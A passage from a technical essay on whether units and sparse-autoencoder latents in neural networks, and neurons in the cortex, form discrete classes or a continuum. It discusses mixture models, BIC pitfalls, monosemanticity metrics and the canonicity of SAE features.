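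Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, uses only covariances. It therefore gives the same components for a mixture model and a dimensional model with the same covariances, so a strong first component is not evidence of a class.

A linear probe also uses labels, but a successful probe does not establish a class either. Suppose the factor model above has 50 indicators and a normally distributed factor, and the upper half of cases on that factor are labelled "yes". A probe that averages the indicators classifies about 97 per cent of cases correctly, even though the label divides the distribution where cases are most concentrated.

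To separate the models, we need to look at more than two indicators at a time. We can take three or four indicators, multiply their deviations from their own averages, and average the product over all cases. The table compares the class from the example with two continuous factors, one normal and one skewed (a gamma distribution with a skewness of 1.5).

| Unobserved variable | Two indicators | Three indicators | Four indicators |
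|---|---|---|---|
| Class with a 20% share | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.33 |
| Normal factor | 0.64 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Skewed factor | 0.64 | 0.77 | 2.61 |

Three indicators are enough to rule out the normal factor, but ruling out the skewed one takes four. No continuous factor can match the whole top row, because a two-valued variable has the smallest fourth moment possible for its skewness. However, a continuous factor with most of its values near two points can come very close, and might be impossible to distinguish from a class in a finite sample.

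### How skewed data produce false classes

Likelihood depends on the whole distribution, not only its covariances, so in principle it can distinguish mixture models from dimensional ones. But most mixture models assume a normal distribution within each class. If the data come from one population that isn't normal, several normal groups can fit its shape better than one. In 2003, the psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed this for models of how people change over time. They simulated non-normal data from a single population, and a two-class model scored better than a one-class model on the usual measures of fit.

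A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Draw 1,000 values from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, where small values are common and larger ones become steadily rarer. There is one population, with no gap anywhere. Three models of these data would score roughly as follows:

- One normal distribution has a BIC of about 2,850.
- Two normal groups, a narrow one around 0.62 with 82 per cent of the cases and a wide one around 2.7 with the rest, have a BIC of at most 2,550.
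- One exponential distribution has a BIC of about 2,010.

Statisticians usually regard a difference of 10 as very strong evidence, and here the model with two false classes beats the single normal distribution by 300. Testing on held-out data would not expose the mistake, because the two-class model does predict new values better than a single normal distribution. The classes can be seen to be unnecessary only when the exponential distribution is included in the comparison. A fair comparison therefore needs a dimensional model with a flexible shape, such as one whose factor can be skewed.

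Neural networks produce several kinds of data that could mislead a mixture model in this way:

- **Values clipped at zero.** Suppose the quantity that an SAE's encoder computes for a latent is normally distributed before the ReLU step. If its average is zero, clipping turns half of the values into exact zeros. A normal group centred on zero can then be as narrow as we like, and its likelihood grows without limit as it narrows. BIC will always favour a "silent" class. The researcher can avoid this by analysing the values before clipping, or by using a model that reads each zero as "zero or less".
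- **TopK selection.** Some SAEs keep only the K largest strengths at each position and set the others to zero. If K is 2, a latent with strength 2.0 survives alongside strengths of 3.0 and 1.9, but becomes zero alongside 3.0 and 2.1. The jump from 2.0 to zero reflects the competition and not a change in the latent's own input. It also makes the latents depend on one another within any class, which violates local independence.
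- **Thresholds.** Other designs set every strength below a fixed threshold to zero. This leaves an empty stretch between zero and the threshold even if the original quantity was smooth.
- **Heavy tails.** If a few values are far larger than the rest, a mixture model may fit a narrow group and a wide group around the same centre. Two groups that differ only in spread should make the researcher suspicious, and a single heavy-tailed distribution is the obvious rival.

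Plots can also mislead. UMAP, a popular program for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, links each point to its nearest neighbours and places neighbours close together where possible. It does not preserve distances or densities faithfully, so a thinly sampled stretch of a continuum can look like a gap between two groups. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, warn of the opposite error, in which separate groups look continuous because the map has too few dimensions. They recommend repeating the analysis with different settings and numbers of dimensions. A UMAP plot is a reasonable source of hypotheses about classes, but researchers have to test them on the original data.

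### Do cortical neurons come in types?

Neuroscientists have spent more than a decade studying whether neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fall into functional types. This question closely resembles the one about units in artificial networks. In these neuroscience studies, each neuron is a case, and its average firing rate in each experimental condition is an indicator.

In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that were making decisions based on more than one sense. They devised a test called PAIRS, which treats each neuron's responses as a vector and measures the angles between it and its nearest neighbours. If neurons come in types, these angles should be smaller than in randomly generated data. They found no evidence of types. Task variables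 and patterns of timing were distributed randomly across the neurons, and the population used different dimensions when the rats decided and when they moved.

Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, came to the opposite conclusion about the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging value. They trained rats on a task that combined perceptual judgements with choices about reward, which gave 42 conditions. They reduced these to 21 dimensions with PCA and clustered the neurons, choosing the number of groups by how stable the groups were under resampling. They found nine groups, each matching one variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence in a decision.

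Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) found a similar result in monkeys. Their paper, *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*, analysed 1,008 neurons from two monkeys that chose between different amounts of two juices. They scaled each response vector to length one, which places it on a sphere, and clustered the resulting points without using any decision variables. They then looked for variables that reproduced the clusters. The best matches included the value of each juice on offer and the identity of the chosen juice. The PAIRS test also indicated clusters.

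Onken and colleagues left the variables until last because comparing two chosen variables can mislead researchers about whether neurons form distinct types. Earlier work had measured how much better one variable explained each neuron than the other, and had treated a dip in the distribution of these differences as a sign of types. Onken and colleagues simulated one compact cluster near the pole of a sphere and one long cluster, without any gaps, along the equator. Comparing two variables at opposite ends of the long cluster produced a dip, because neurons in its middle were closer to a third variable at the pole. Another choice of variables produced no dip, even though the two clusters were separate. An interpretability researcher who compares units along two hand-picked directions could likewise see types within a continuous cluster or miss clusters that are separate.

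All these tests use a narrow definition of a continuum. Onken and colleagues compared their clusters with points spread evenly over the sphere and with data in which they had shuffled the neurons separately for each type of trial. Shuffling removes the correlations between trial types, so a stretched cloud with no gaps would also have differed from the shuffled data.

A later version of PAIRS, called ePAIRS, partly fixes this by taking the variance structure of the data into account, so a stretched cloud of data points no longer counts as evidence of types. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making*, a study of mice, applied ePAIRS by summarising each neuron's activity over time in 26 numbers and comparing the angles between neighbours with those in random samples from a 26-dimensional normal distribution. But a continuum need not be normally distributed.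 ePAIRS would also count a continuum as evidence of types if most neurons in it responded weakly to most variables and strongly to a few.

The same limit applies to Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*. They recorded from 515 neurons in the prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex of mice that compared two tones and remembered the answer for a second before responding. Each neuron had 16 indicators, one for each combination of four tone pairs and four task periods. The ePAIRS test rejected a single normal cloud in both regions. Osako and colleagues then fitted mixtures of normal groups and used BIC to choose the number of groups, which was four in the prefrontal cortex and three in the parietal cortex. As the exponential example shows, BIC can choose several normal groups for data that have no classes.

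Evidence that was not used to form the clusters is more persuasive. Hirokawa and colleagues found that neurons projecting to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, represented a single decision variable, integrated value. This links what a neuron responds to with where it sends its signals, and a natural kind should support inferences like this. In Osako and colleagues' data, neurons in the same cluster mostly fluctuated together more than neurons in different clusters did, but the clusters did not differ in their electrical waveforms or locations. Disabling particular clusters in an artificial network trained to reproduce the mouse data disrupted particular computations, though this is only indirect evidence about the mice.

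Bayones and colleagues review work on several cortical areas and favour a continuum. They rely largely on UMAP maps of neurons from touch experiments, including some of their own, in which response profiles formed one continuous cloud under a range of settings. These maps are weaker evidence than a fitted comparison of models. Independently of the maps, they also point out that a population can represent two variables along nearly perpendicular directions even if almost every neuron responds to both. Distinct directions for, say, harmfulness and politeness would therefore not imply distinct types of units.

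Onken and colleagues suggest that the conflicting results reflect real differences between brain regions, with types of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex and none in areas such as the parietal cortex. That can't be the whole explanation, because Osako and colleagues found clusters in the parietal cortex of mice, where Raposo and colleagues had found none in rats. The species, tasks and tests all differed, and nobody can yet say which of these differences matters. *Sequence Learning Induces Selectivity to Multiple Task Parameters in Mouse Somatosensory Cortex* extends the evidence to a sensory area, reporting that neurons' responses in trained mice were more alike than in any of 10,000 random datasets.

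Some conclusions hold whether or not each neuron is assigned to a single category. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, revisited their earlier finding that different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent different decision variables. The earlier analysis had assigned each neuron to exactly one variable. They repeated it with a method that allows a neuron several variables but favours small sets, and found that the organisation by layer did not depend on assigning each neuron only one.

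### Mixtures fitted to language models

In language models, researchers have mostly fitted mixtures to activations, so the cases are positions in text and not units. The largest effort is by Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, who used a mixture of factor analysers, a kind of factor mixture model. Each component has a centre μ and a small set of directions *W* along which its members vary:

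*x* = μ + *Wz* + noise,

where *z* is a list of normally distributed factors. An activation thus has both a region and a position within it. Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, with ten directions each, to 100 million activations from two layers each of the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a broad theme, such as film genres, where directions within the component separated fantasy from television comedy and spy stories. In one set of tests, researchers try to change one fact in the network's computation, such as a city's continent, without disturbing others. The mixture scored 86 per cent for continents in Gemma, against 72 per cent for an SAE and 70 per cent for PCA.

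Shafran and colleagues then repeated the tests with only the centres of the components. The scores hardly changed for continents, languages and countries, but fell from 80 to 39 per cent for a task in which the network had to keep track of the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Knowing the region was therefore enough for some variables but not for others, which also required the position within the region. These results do not show that the regions are classes, because a researcher who divided a continuum into small enough regions could also read a variable from the region alone.

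Many components seem to be pieces of something larger. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 components and found that 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Happiness and surprise had separate components within a wider region for emotions. They interpret such neighbourhoods as curved structures covered by many locally flat patches, and suspect that adding components mainly splits broad concepts further. The average distance between centres also depended on how they started the fitting. It was 72, 108 or 144 across three starting methods, which makes it harder to treat any one list of components as the network's own.

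The numbers of components were chosen in advance. BIC would be a poor way to choose them because the sample is so large. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so an extra component adds about 45,000 parameters. With 100 million activations, adding a component improves BIC even if the average log-likelihood per activation rises by only 0.004. Almost any curve or skew in the data could produce a rise that small.

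A further complication is that text consists of discrete tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes, so activations may form real clusters simply because the same token occurs many times. Gemma had more of these narrow, single-token components, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 components. The activations for the token "in" may form a real class, but that would not show whether "deceptive" or "harmful" is one.

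*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for finding concepts in activations, takes a mixture of 9,000 components as given and selects one to represent each concept. It scores each component by its average probability of membership among examples of the concept minus its average among other examples, then selects the component with the highest score. Some component will score highest even if the concept is spread over a dozen neighbouring components, as emotions were for Shafran and colleagues.

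*From Attention to Atoms* (2025) proposes a language model that builds its internal vectors from a learned dictionary of wave-like patterns. After training, the paper fits a mixture of normal distributions to the dictionary's coefficients, with each distribution representing a group. For simplicity, the fit often assumes that coefficients are uncorrelated within each group. It can then represent correlation within a real group only by adding more groups.

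These studies use mixtures to describe activations and do not test them against a continuum. Shafran and colleagues compare their mixture with PCA and SAEs on practical tasks, which measures how useful each description is but does not show which structure the activations have. A direct test could start with one neighbourhood, such as the emotion components, and fit both a mixture and a single curved surface to the same activations. The surface model should allow the density of activations to vary, so that uneven density alone does not favour the mixture. If the emotions are separate classes, the mixture should better predict activations from held-out documents, and few activations should lie between neighbouring centres. The texts should include mixed and faint emotions, so that any gaps between centres are not caused by the choice of texts.

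## Monosemantic and polysemantic units

The mixtures that researchers have fitted to language models divide up activations, but "monosemantic" and "polysemantic" are labels for units. If the labels mark two classes, most units should clearly belong to one or the other, but if they mark the ends of a scale, researchers have to choose how much mixing makes a unit polysemantic. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that the field has no agreed way to measure monosemanticity. The measures in use disagree, partly because they measure different properties.

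### What the verdict depends on

Suppose a unit activates only on pictures of cats and dogs. It represents one property if a researcher sorts animals into mammals, birds and fish, but two if the researcher sorts them by species. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) therefore defines monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence of monosemanticity. According to Zhang and Wang, this evidence also depends on the test inputs, the model that describes the unit and the model that judges the description.

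A unit that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is "pets" and polysemantic if cats and dogs are separate categories, but this doesn't make the label arbitrary. One could call any unit monosemantic by inventing a contrived category for it, such as "cats and tax law", so a fair test fixes the level of detail before anyone looks at the unit. A unit that responds to cats and tax law is then polysemantic at any level people normally use, because the two are unrelated.

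A unit that responds to both cats and dogs can look like a cat detector if the test pictures include cats but no dogs. It can also look like one if researchers examine only the inputs that activate it most strongly. If cats activate the unit at strengths of 8 to 10 and dogs at 2 to 3, its twenty strongest examples will probably all be cats. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who helped to introduce SAEs, warned in 2023 that some polysemanticity might be "hiding in low activations" (quoted in Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026).

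Even with complete information, mixing would come in degrees. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the shares of a unit's total activation that come from each property. The effective number of properties is then

1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

The effective number of properties a unit responds to can be calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares of its response. This number is 2 for an even split between two properties, 1.22 for a split of 90 to 10, and 1.02 for 99 to 1. Monosemantic and polysemantic units could still be two distinct classes, but only if few units had values in between.

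### Describing a unit and predicting its activity

The most common score comes from the usual check on automatic labels, in which a model predicts from a unit's description which new passages will activate it. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it, the score is the share of correct predictions:

score = (1/*M*) Σ **1**[*ŷ*ₘ = *y*ₘ],

where *M* is the number of passages, *y*ₘ is 1 if passage *m* activates the unit and 0 if not, *ŷ*ₘ is the prediction, and **1**[…] equals 1 when the two agree. If half the passages activate the unit, guessing scores 0.5.

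*Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied this score to a language model that keeps only its most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The test used 100 neurons, with ten passages that activated each neuron and ten that didn't. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width and 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Sparsity therefore makes neurons much easier to describe. But the average doesn't show how the scores are distributed. Every neuron could score about 0.87, or 73 could score 1.0 and 27 could score 0.5. The sample of activating passages was also weighted by activation strength, so weak activations counted for less.

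A more basic problem is that a unit can be easy to describe and still respond to several properties. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Suppose a test has five passages that mention Socrates, five that mention Los Angeles, and ten on which the latent is inactive. With the description "Socrates", a judge predicts the latent's activity correctly on 15 of the 20 passages, for a score of 0.75. "Socrates or Los Angeles" scores 1.0, although the latent has two unrelated meanings. If the test passages are instead a random sample of text, they may include neither topic. In that case, any description that leads the judge to predict inactivity on every passage scores 1.0.

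Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed the score five times on the same SAE. It averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of less than about 0.016 between two single runs could be noise. That is good repeatability, but it doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. Chanin tested other SAE benchmarks on artificial activations whose true properties were known, but could not test this score that way because it needs real text to describe.

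### Weighting by dominance

Averaging over all latents gives a latent that contributes a great deal to the activations the same weight as one that contributes almost nothing. Zhang and Wang therefore define the dominance of latent *i* on input *x* as its share of the total strength:

ρᵢ(*x*) = |*z*ᵢ(*x*)| / (|*z*₁(*x*)| + … + |*z*ₙ(*x*)|).

If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is their share of the total strength, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is its average over inputs, so a latent that contributes 0.6 on one input in a hundred and is inactive on the others has a mean dominance of 0.006. Mean dominance is very unevenly distributed. In a typical SAE with thousands of latents, the ten that fire most often supply 7.8 per cent of the total strength, and in some SAEs they supply more than 30 per cent.

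Zhang and Wang's benchmark, DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), sorts latents into quarters by mean dominance and tests a sample from each. The judge sees a latent's description and three passages, one each from the low, middle and high range of the latent's activation, and puts the passages in order. A random guess is right one time in six. Because the test includes the middle range, it can reveal a property that only shows up there. In a check with 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang compared each correct description with one that swapped the middle and high levels. DAME gave the correct description the higher score in all 80 cases, whereas tests that measure only whether a latent is active did so in at most 22.

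Zhang and Wang then evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65 per cent of the SAEs and persisted when they compared latents that fire about equally often. Two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant difference. In the BatchTopK design, accuracy rose steadily from 61.5 per cent in the most dominant quarter to 65.2, 67.1 and 69.9 in the others. This looks like a graded relation, although averages can't rule out two classes whose proportions change from quarter to quarter.

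All these tests measure when a latent is active, not how it affects the model's output. Zhang and Wang describe two latents in an SAE for the small language model Pythia-160M, one active on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57, but they fired together only seven times. Yet their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activation changed the model's output in much the same way. A researcher would list two properties after reading the passages that activate the latents, but might list only one after looking just at their effects.

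### Units that miss cases

A description can fit every passage that activates a unit but also fit many passages that don't activate it. Such a unit has low sensitivity, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines as the probability that a latent activates on texts similar to its known examples. An auditor who used a latent labelled "harmful requests" as an alarm would need to know its sensitivity, because the latent might activate only on harmful requests but miss half of them.

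For each latent, a language model was given 15 activating passages and asked for ten new ones like them. The prompt included no description of the latent, because a poor one could make a sensitive latent look insensitive. The sensitivity score is the share of the new passages that activate the latent. To check the new passages, people compared some that had failed to activate a latent with that latent's known examples. They judged 79 per cent of these passages "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83 per cent of passages that had activated the latent.

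Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from an SAE with about a million, and kept the 2,061 that were common enough and fired on shortened passages. Most had high sensitivity, but the scores covered the whole range. Of the 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for description and prediction, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24. Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

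Some of the spread is noise from using only ten texts. A latent that would activate on 80 per cent of suitable texts has a 12 per cent chance of scoring 0.6 or less. Such noise would produce too few low scores to explain the 23 latents at the bottom, but it would blur any gap between sensitive and insensitive latents. On the evidence so far, sensitivity is a graded property, and calling a latent "insensitive" requires a cut-off that depends on how serious a missed case is.

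### Word forms, word pieces and concepts

A unit that activates on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers appears to combine two concepts. It could also be a detector for the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two explanations using 407 ambiguous words and nine language models. They compared neuron activity for pairs of sentences that shared a word and its meaning, only the word, only the meaning, or neither. The contribution of word form is

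*R* = (word only − meaning only) / (both − neither),

where each term is the average similarity of the neurons' activity in that condition. A positive value means that sharing a word makes activity more similar than sharing a meaning does. *R* was positive in every model. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it fell from 0.74 in early layers to 0.29 in late ones, as one would expect if the model gradually works out which meaning the writer intended.

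Ait Hou and Hwa classified units by the distance, in standard deviations, between their average activations for a word's two senses. They called neurons above 2 sense-selective and active neurons below 0.5 sense-blind, and left those in between unlabelled. In SAEs, 18 to 36 per cent of the latents active on ambiguous words were sense-blind, though this share depends on the cut-off.

The classification supports some predictions, but the causal evidence is strong for only one of the two groups of sense-selective neurons and weak for the other. When Ait Hou and Hwa switched off the GPT-2 neurons selective for one sense of a word, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Switching off neurons that don't distinguish the senses changed it by 0.17 and −0.07 respectively. For the neurons selective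 for the other sense, however, the effect was 0.55, and switching off random neurons changed perplexity by up to 0.64 in the opposite direction.

The label "sense-blind" also covers latents that are not word detectors. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a latent that does not distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". They say it encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it can hardly be a detector for any particular word. It might track something common to most text, in which case it would be neither a word detector nor a mixture of concepts.

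While trying to replicate Anthropic's work with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found two latents that had similar labels but behaved differently. One, in layer 18 of 32, was labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and matched its label, activating on "coffee", "espresso", and coffee terms in German and Japanese. Strengthening it changed the completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. The other, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee", but it activated on the word piece "coff" and therefore also on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket".

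The layer-29 latent has one meaning at the level of word pieces and at least two at the level of concepts. The latent behaved consistently, and its activation pattern correctly predicted the effect of suppressing it, but its label was wrong and did not predict that effect. The label was probably wrong because coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so the passages used to write it would rarely have mentioned a coffin. Ronge and colleagues found similar behaviour in a "Morocco" latent that activates on "mor", and in a latent for exposure to hazards that also activates on photographic exposure. They chose their examples by hand, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such latents are. They recommend testing a label on inputs that share the word but not the concept.

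### Networks that have learned nothing

Since these scores depend so much on the text, some of a unit's apparent meaning may come from the text and not from the network. Comparison with a null model, in which there is nothing to find, can show how much. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same networks with random weights. One random version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while others randomised those too.

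For 100 latents from each SAE, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the latent's description whether the marks were in the right places. Heap and colleagues measured how often it rated a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, with 0.5 being chance. The results for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained network with fresh random noise at every occurrence. The score fell almost to chance, so the method does not give everything a high score.

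Random networks probably score well because they preserve the identity of each token. Even with random weights, a network represents "the" differently from "river", and an SAE can find a latent for each. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token *t*. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. So a simple measure can separate the two kinds of network even where the interpretability score does not.

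Other researchers have mostly accepted the result and questioned what follows from it. A contributor to the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers considered the result valid but thought the scoring procedure partly explained it. This explanation fits the entropy result, since a latent for a single token is the easiest to describe. Heap and colleagues themselves say that SAEs may well capture more in trained networks than in random ones.

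Their result shows that a latent can be monosemantic without being part of what the network learned. The label is still accurate, since a latent that activates only on "the" is monosemantic whether or not the network has learned anything, but it is less projectible than many researchers had hoped.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the opposite, randomising parts of the SAE while leaving the network trained. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random starting direction. The average score for description and prediction was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. This null model is weaker than it sounds, because a direction can stay that close to its start and still gain a learned component of 0.6, and the encoder, which decides when the latent is active, was still trained. When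 Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Randomness in when latents fire therefore lowers the score much more than randomness in their directions, as expected, since the test only concerns firing.

### Two apparent divides

Two studies describe their units as falling into two populations. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained an SAE with 50 latents on a system that recommends fashion products. They scored each latent by the similarity of the products that activate it:

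score = Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ sim(*i*, *j*) / Σ *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ,

where the sums run over pairs of products, *a*ᵢ is the latent's strength on product *i*, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two products' vectors. The scores ran from about 0.08 to 0.20, with one cluster at 0.08–0.11 and another at 0.16–0.19. Alfasi and colleagues suggest that there are two qualitatively distinct populations, one broad and one specialised.

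This is weak evidence for two types. Fifty cases are far fewer than the 300 that taxometric researchers recommend, and a single measurement can have two peaks even when there are no distinct classes. The SAE's Matryoshka design also favours a difference between early and late latents, because the first five latents must reconstruct each product as well as they can on their own, then the first ten, and so on. Early latents therefore have to be broad, while later ones can specialise. The earliest latents did have the lowest scores, and those numbered 36 and above had the highest.

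A low score can also reflect a broad meaning rather than a mixture of meanings. One of the earliest latents had a coherent label, women's apparel, but one of the lowest scores, because that category includes many dissimilar products. A latent for all clothing would likewise score lower than one for sandals, although each has a single meaning at its own level of detail.

The study by Dravid and colleagues is a better candidate. It looks at Rosetta neurons, which recur in separately trained networks. To find them, the researchers ran two language models on the same text of about 10 million tokens and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. Two neurons match if each is the one most correlated with the other. Across models with between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with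 an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7, so ten times as many neurons give only three to five times as many matches. Untrained networks gave few matches and no such trend, so this measure distinguishes trained networks from untrained ones, which the interpretability score failed to do.

Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew. For each neuron, Dravid and colleagues computed how strongly its output points towards each word in the vocabulary, and measured the kurtosis of these values, which is high when a few words stand out from the rest. Average kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For image models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most and asked whether the pictures shared a single visual feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others.

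Dravid and colleagues used the activity of one Rosetta neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of code in several languages. This method had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.98, compared with 0.09 for a non-Rosetta neuron that also activated on JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection. A natural kind should support further inferences of this sort, but the result comes from only one neuron, which was chosen because it was selective for JavaScript.

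But averages that move apart don't establish two classes. The matching rule gives every neuron a yes or a no, however close the runner-up was, and the set of Rosetta neurons shrinks when researchers require a match in more models. Dravid and colleagues' own theory contains no gap. It ranks the properties that a network could represent by importance and gives the property at rank *r* an isolation score

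*s*(*r*) = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1, or zero if this is negative,

which compares the property's signal in its best neuron with interference from other properties. Here β, which is greater than 1, describes how quickly importance declines with rank, and *r*₀ grows with the size of the network. A property gets a Rosetta neuron if *s* exceeds a threshold τ.

With β = 2, *r*₀ = 100 and τ = 1.5, the property at rank 63 scores 1.52 and gets a Rosetta neuron, while the one at rank 64 scores 1.44 and does not. In a network about four times as large, *r*₀ is 200 and the cut falls between ranks 126 and 127, which score 1.52 and 1.48. The average score above the cut roughly doubles, from about 258 to 519, but the properties just on either side of it are as similar as before. So a smooth scale can produce the polarisation that Dravid and colleagues observed. Their results are good evidence that the scale stretches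 as networks grow, but they don't show whether it has a gap.

### A test that would decide

None of these studies establishes two classes, and most are easier to explain by a graded score with a chosen threshold. A direct test would treat each unit as a case and use several scores as indicators. The sample should consist of several thousand latents drawn at random from one SAE, including the rare ones that Tian and colleagues had to leave out. Suitable indicators would be:

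- accuracy at ordering passages by activation, as in DAME;
- similarity of the activating passages, measured with a separate model so that the SAE's own geometry doesn't influence the result;
- sensitivity, with 100 new texts per latent instead of ten;
- the correlation with the closest latent in a separately trained network.

If there are two classes, MAXCOV should give a peaked curve and the CCFI should be well above 0.6. A mixture model should also predict held-out latents better than a model with one skewed dimension. The researcher would have to check that the indicators don't correlate just because common latents score differently from rare ones on all of them.

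She could create units with two unrelated meanings by adding together the strengths of randomly chosen pairs of latents. If the procedure can't separate these from the original latents, she can conclude little from its results on the rest. She should also try uneven mixtures, such as 90 to 10, to find out how much mixing the indicators can detect. As another control, she could apply the first three indicators to an SAE trained on a random network. If the same two classes appeared there, they would come from the text or the SAE's design, not from anything the network had learned.

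To test whether the boundary between monosemantic and polysemantic units depends on the choice of description, a researcher should classify the units using descriptions at two levels of detail, such as "mammals" and "cats". Units that combine unrelated properties should remain polysemantic at both levels. If many units change class when the descriptions become finer, the boundary reflects the choice of description, and anyone who calls a unit monosemantic would have to specify the level.

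## Sparse autoencoder features as basic units

A latent can respond to exactly one property and still be an accident of the SAE's training. Another training run might have produced different, equally coherent latents without this one. So even if every latent had a single clear meaning, we still wouldn't know whether latents were the right units.

Many researchers who took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoped that the features SAEs learn, called latents, were a network's basic units. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) quotes an earlier hope to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model" and then to check, for example, that the model will never lie. This assumes that a network has one determinate list of basic features, and that a good enough dictionary (the list of directions an SAE learns) recovers it. *Sparse Autoencoders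 Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such a list canonical. If latents formed a list that was unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no item on it breaks down into smaller ones, they would be to a network roughly what the elements are to chemistry.

### Missing latents and divisible ones

Leask and colleagues tested completeness by stitching, or moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the new latent adds missing information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 they simply counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE.

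In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The nearest directions in the smaller SAE had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher on inputs where this latent fired than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Reconstruction error kept falling as the SAEs grew, from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, the largest size tested. This alone is weak evidence against the strong claim, because its defenders can say that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, as early tables of the elements were.

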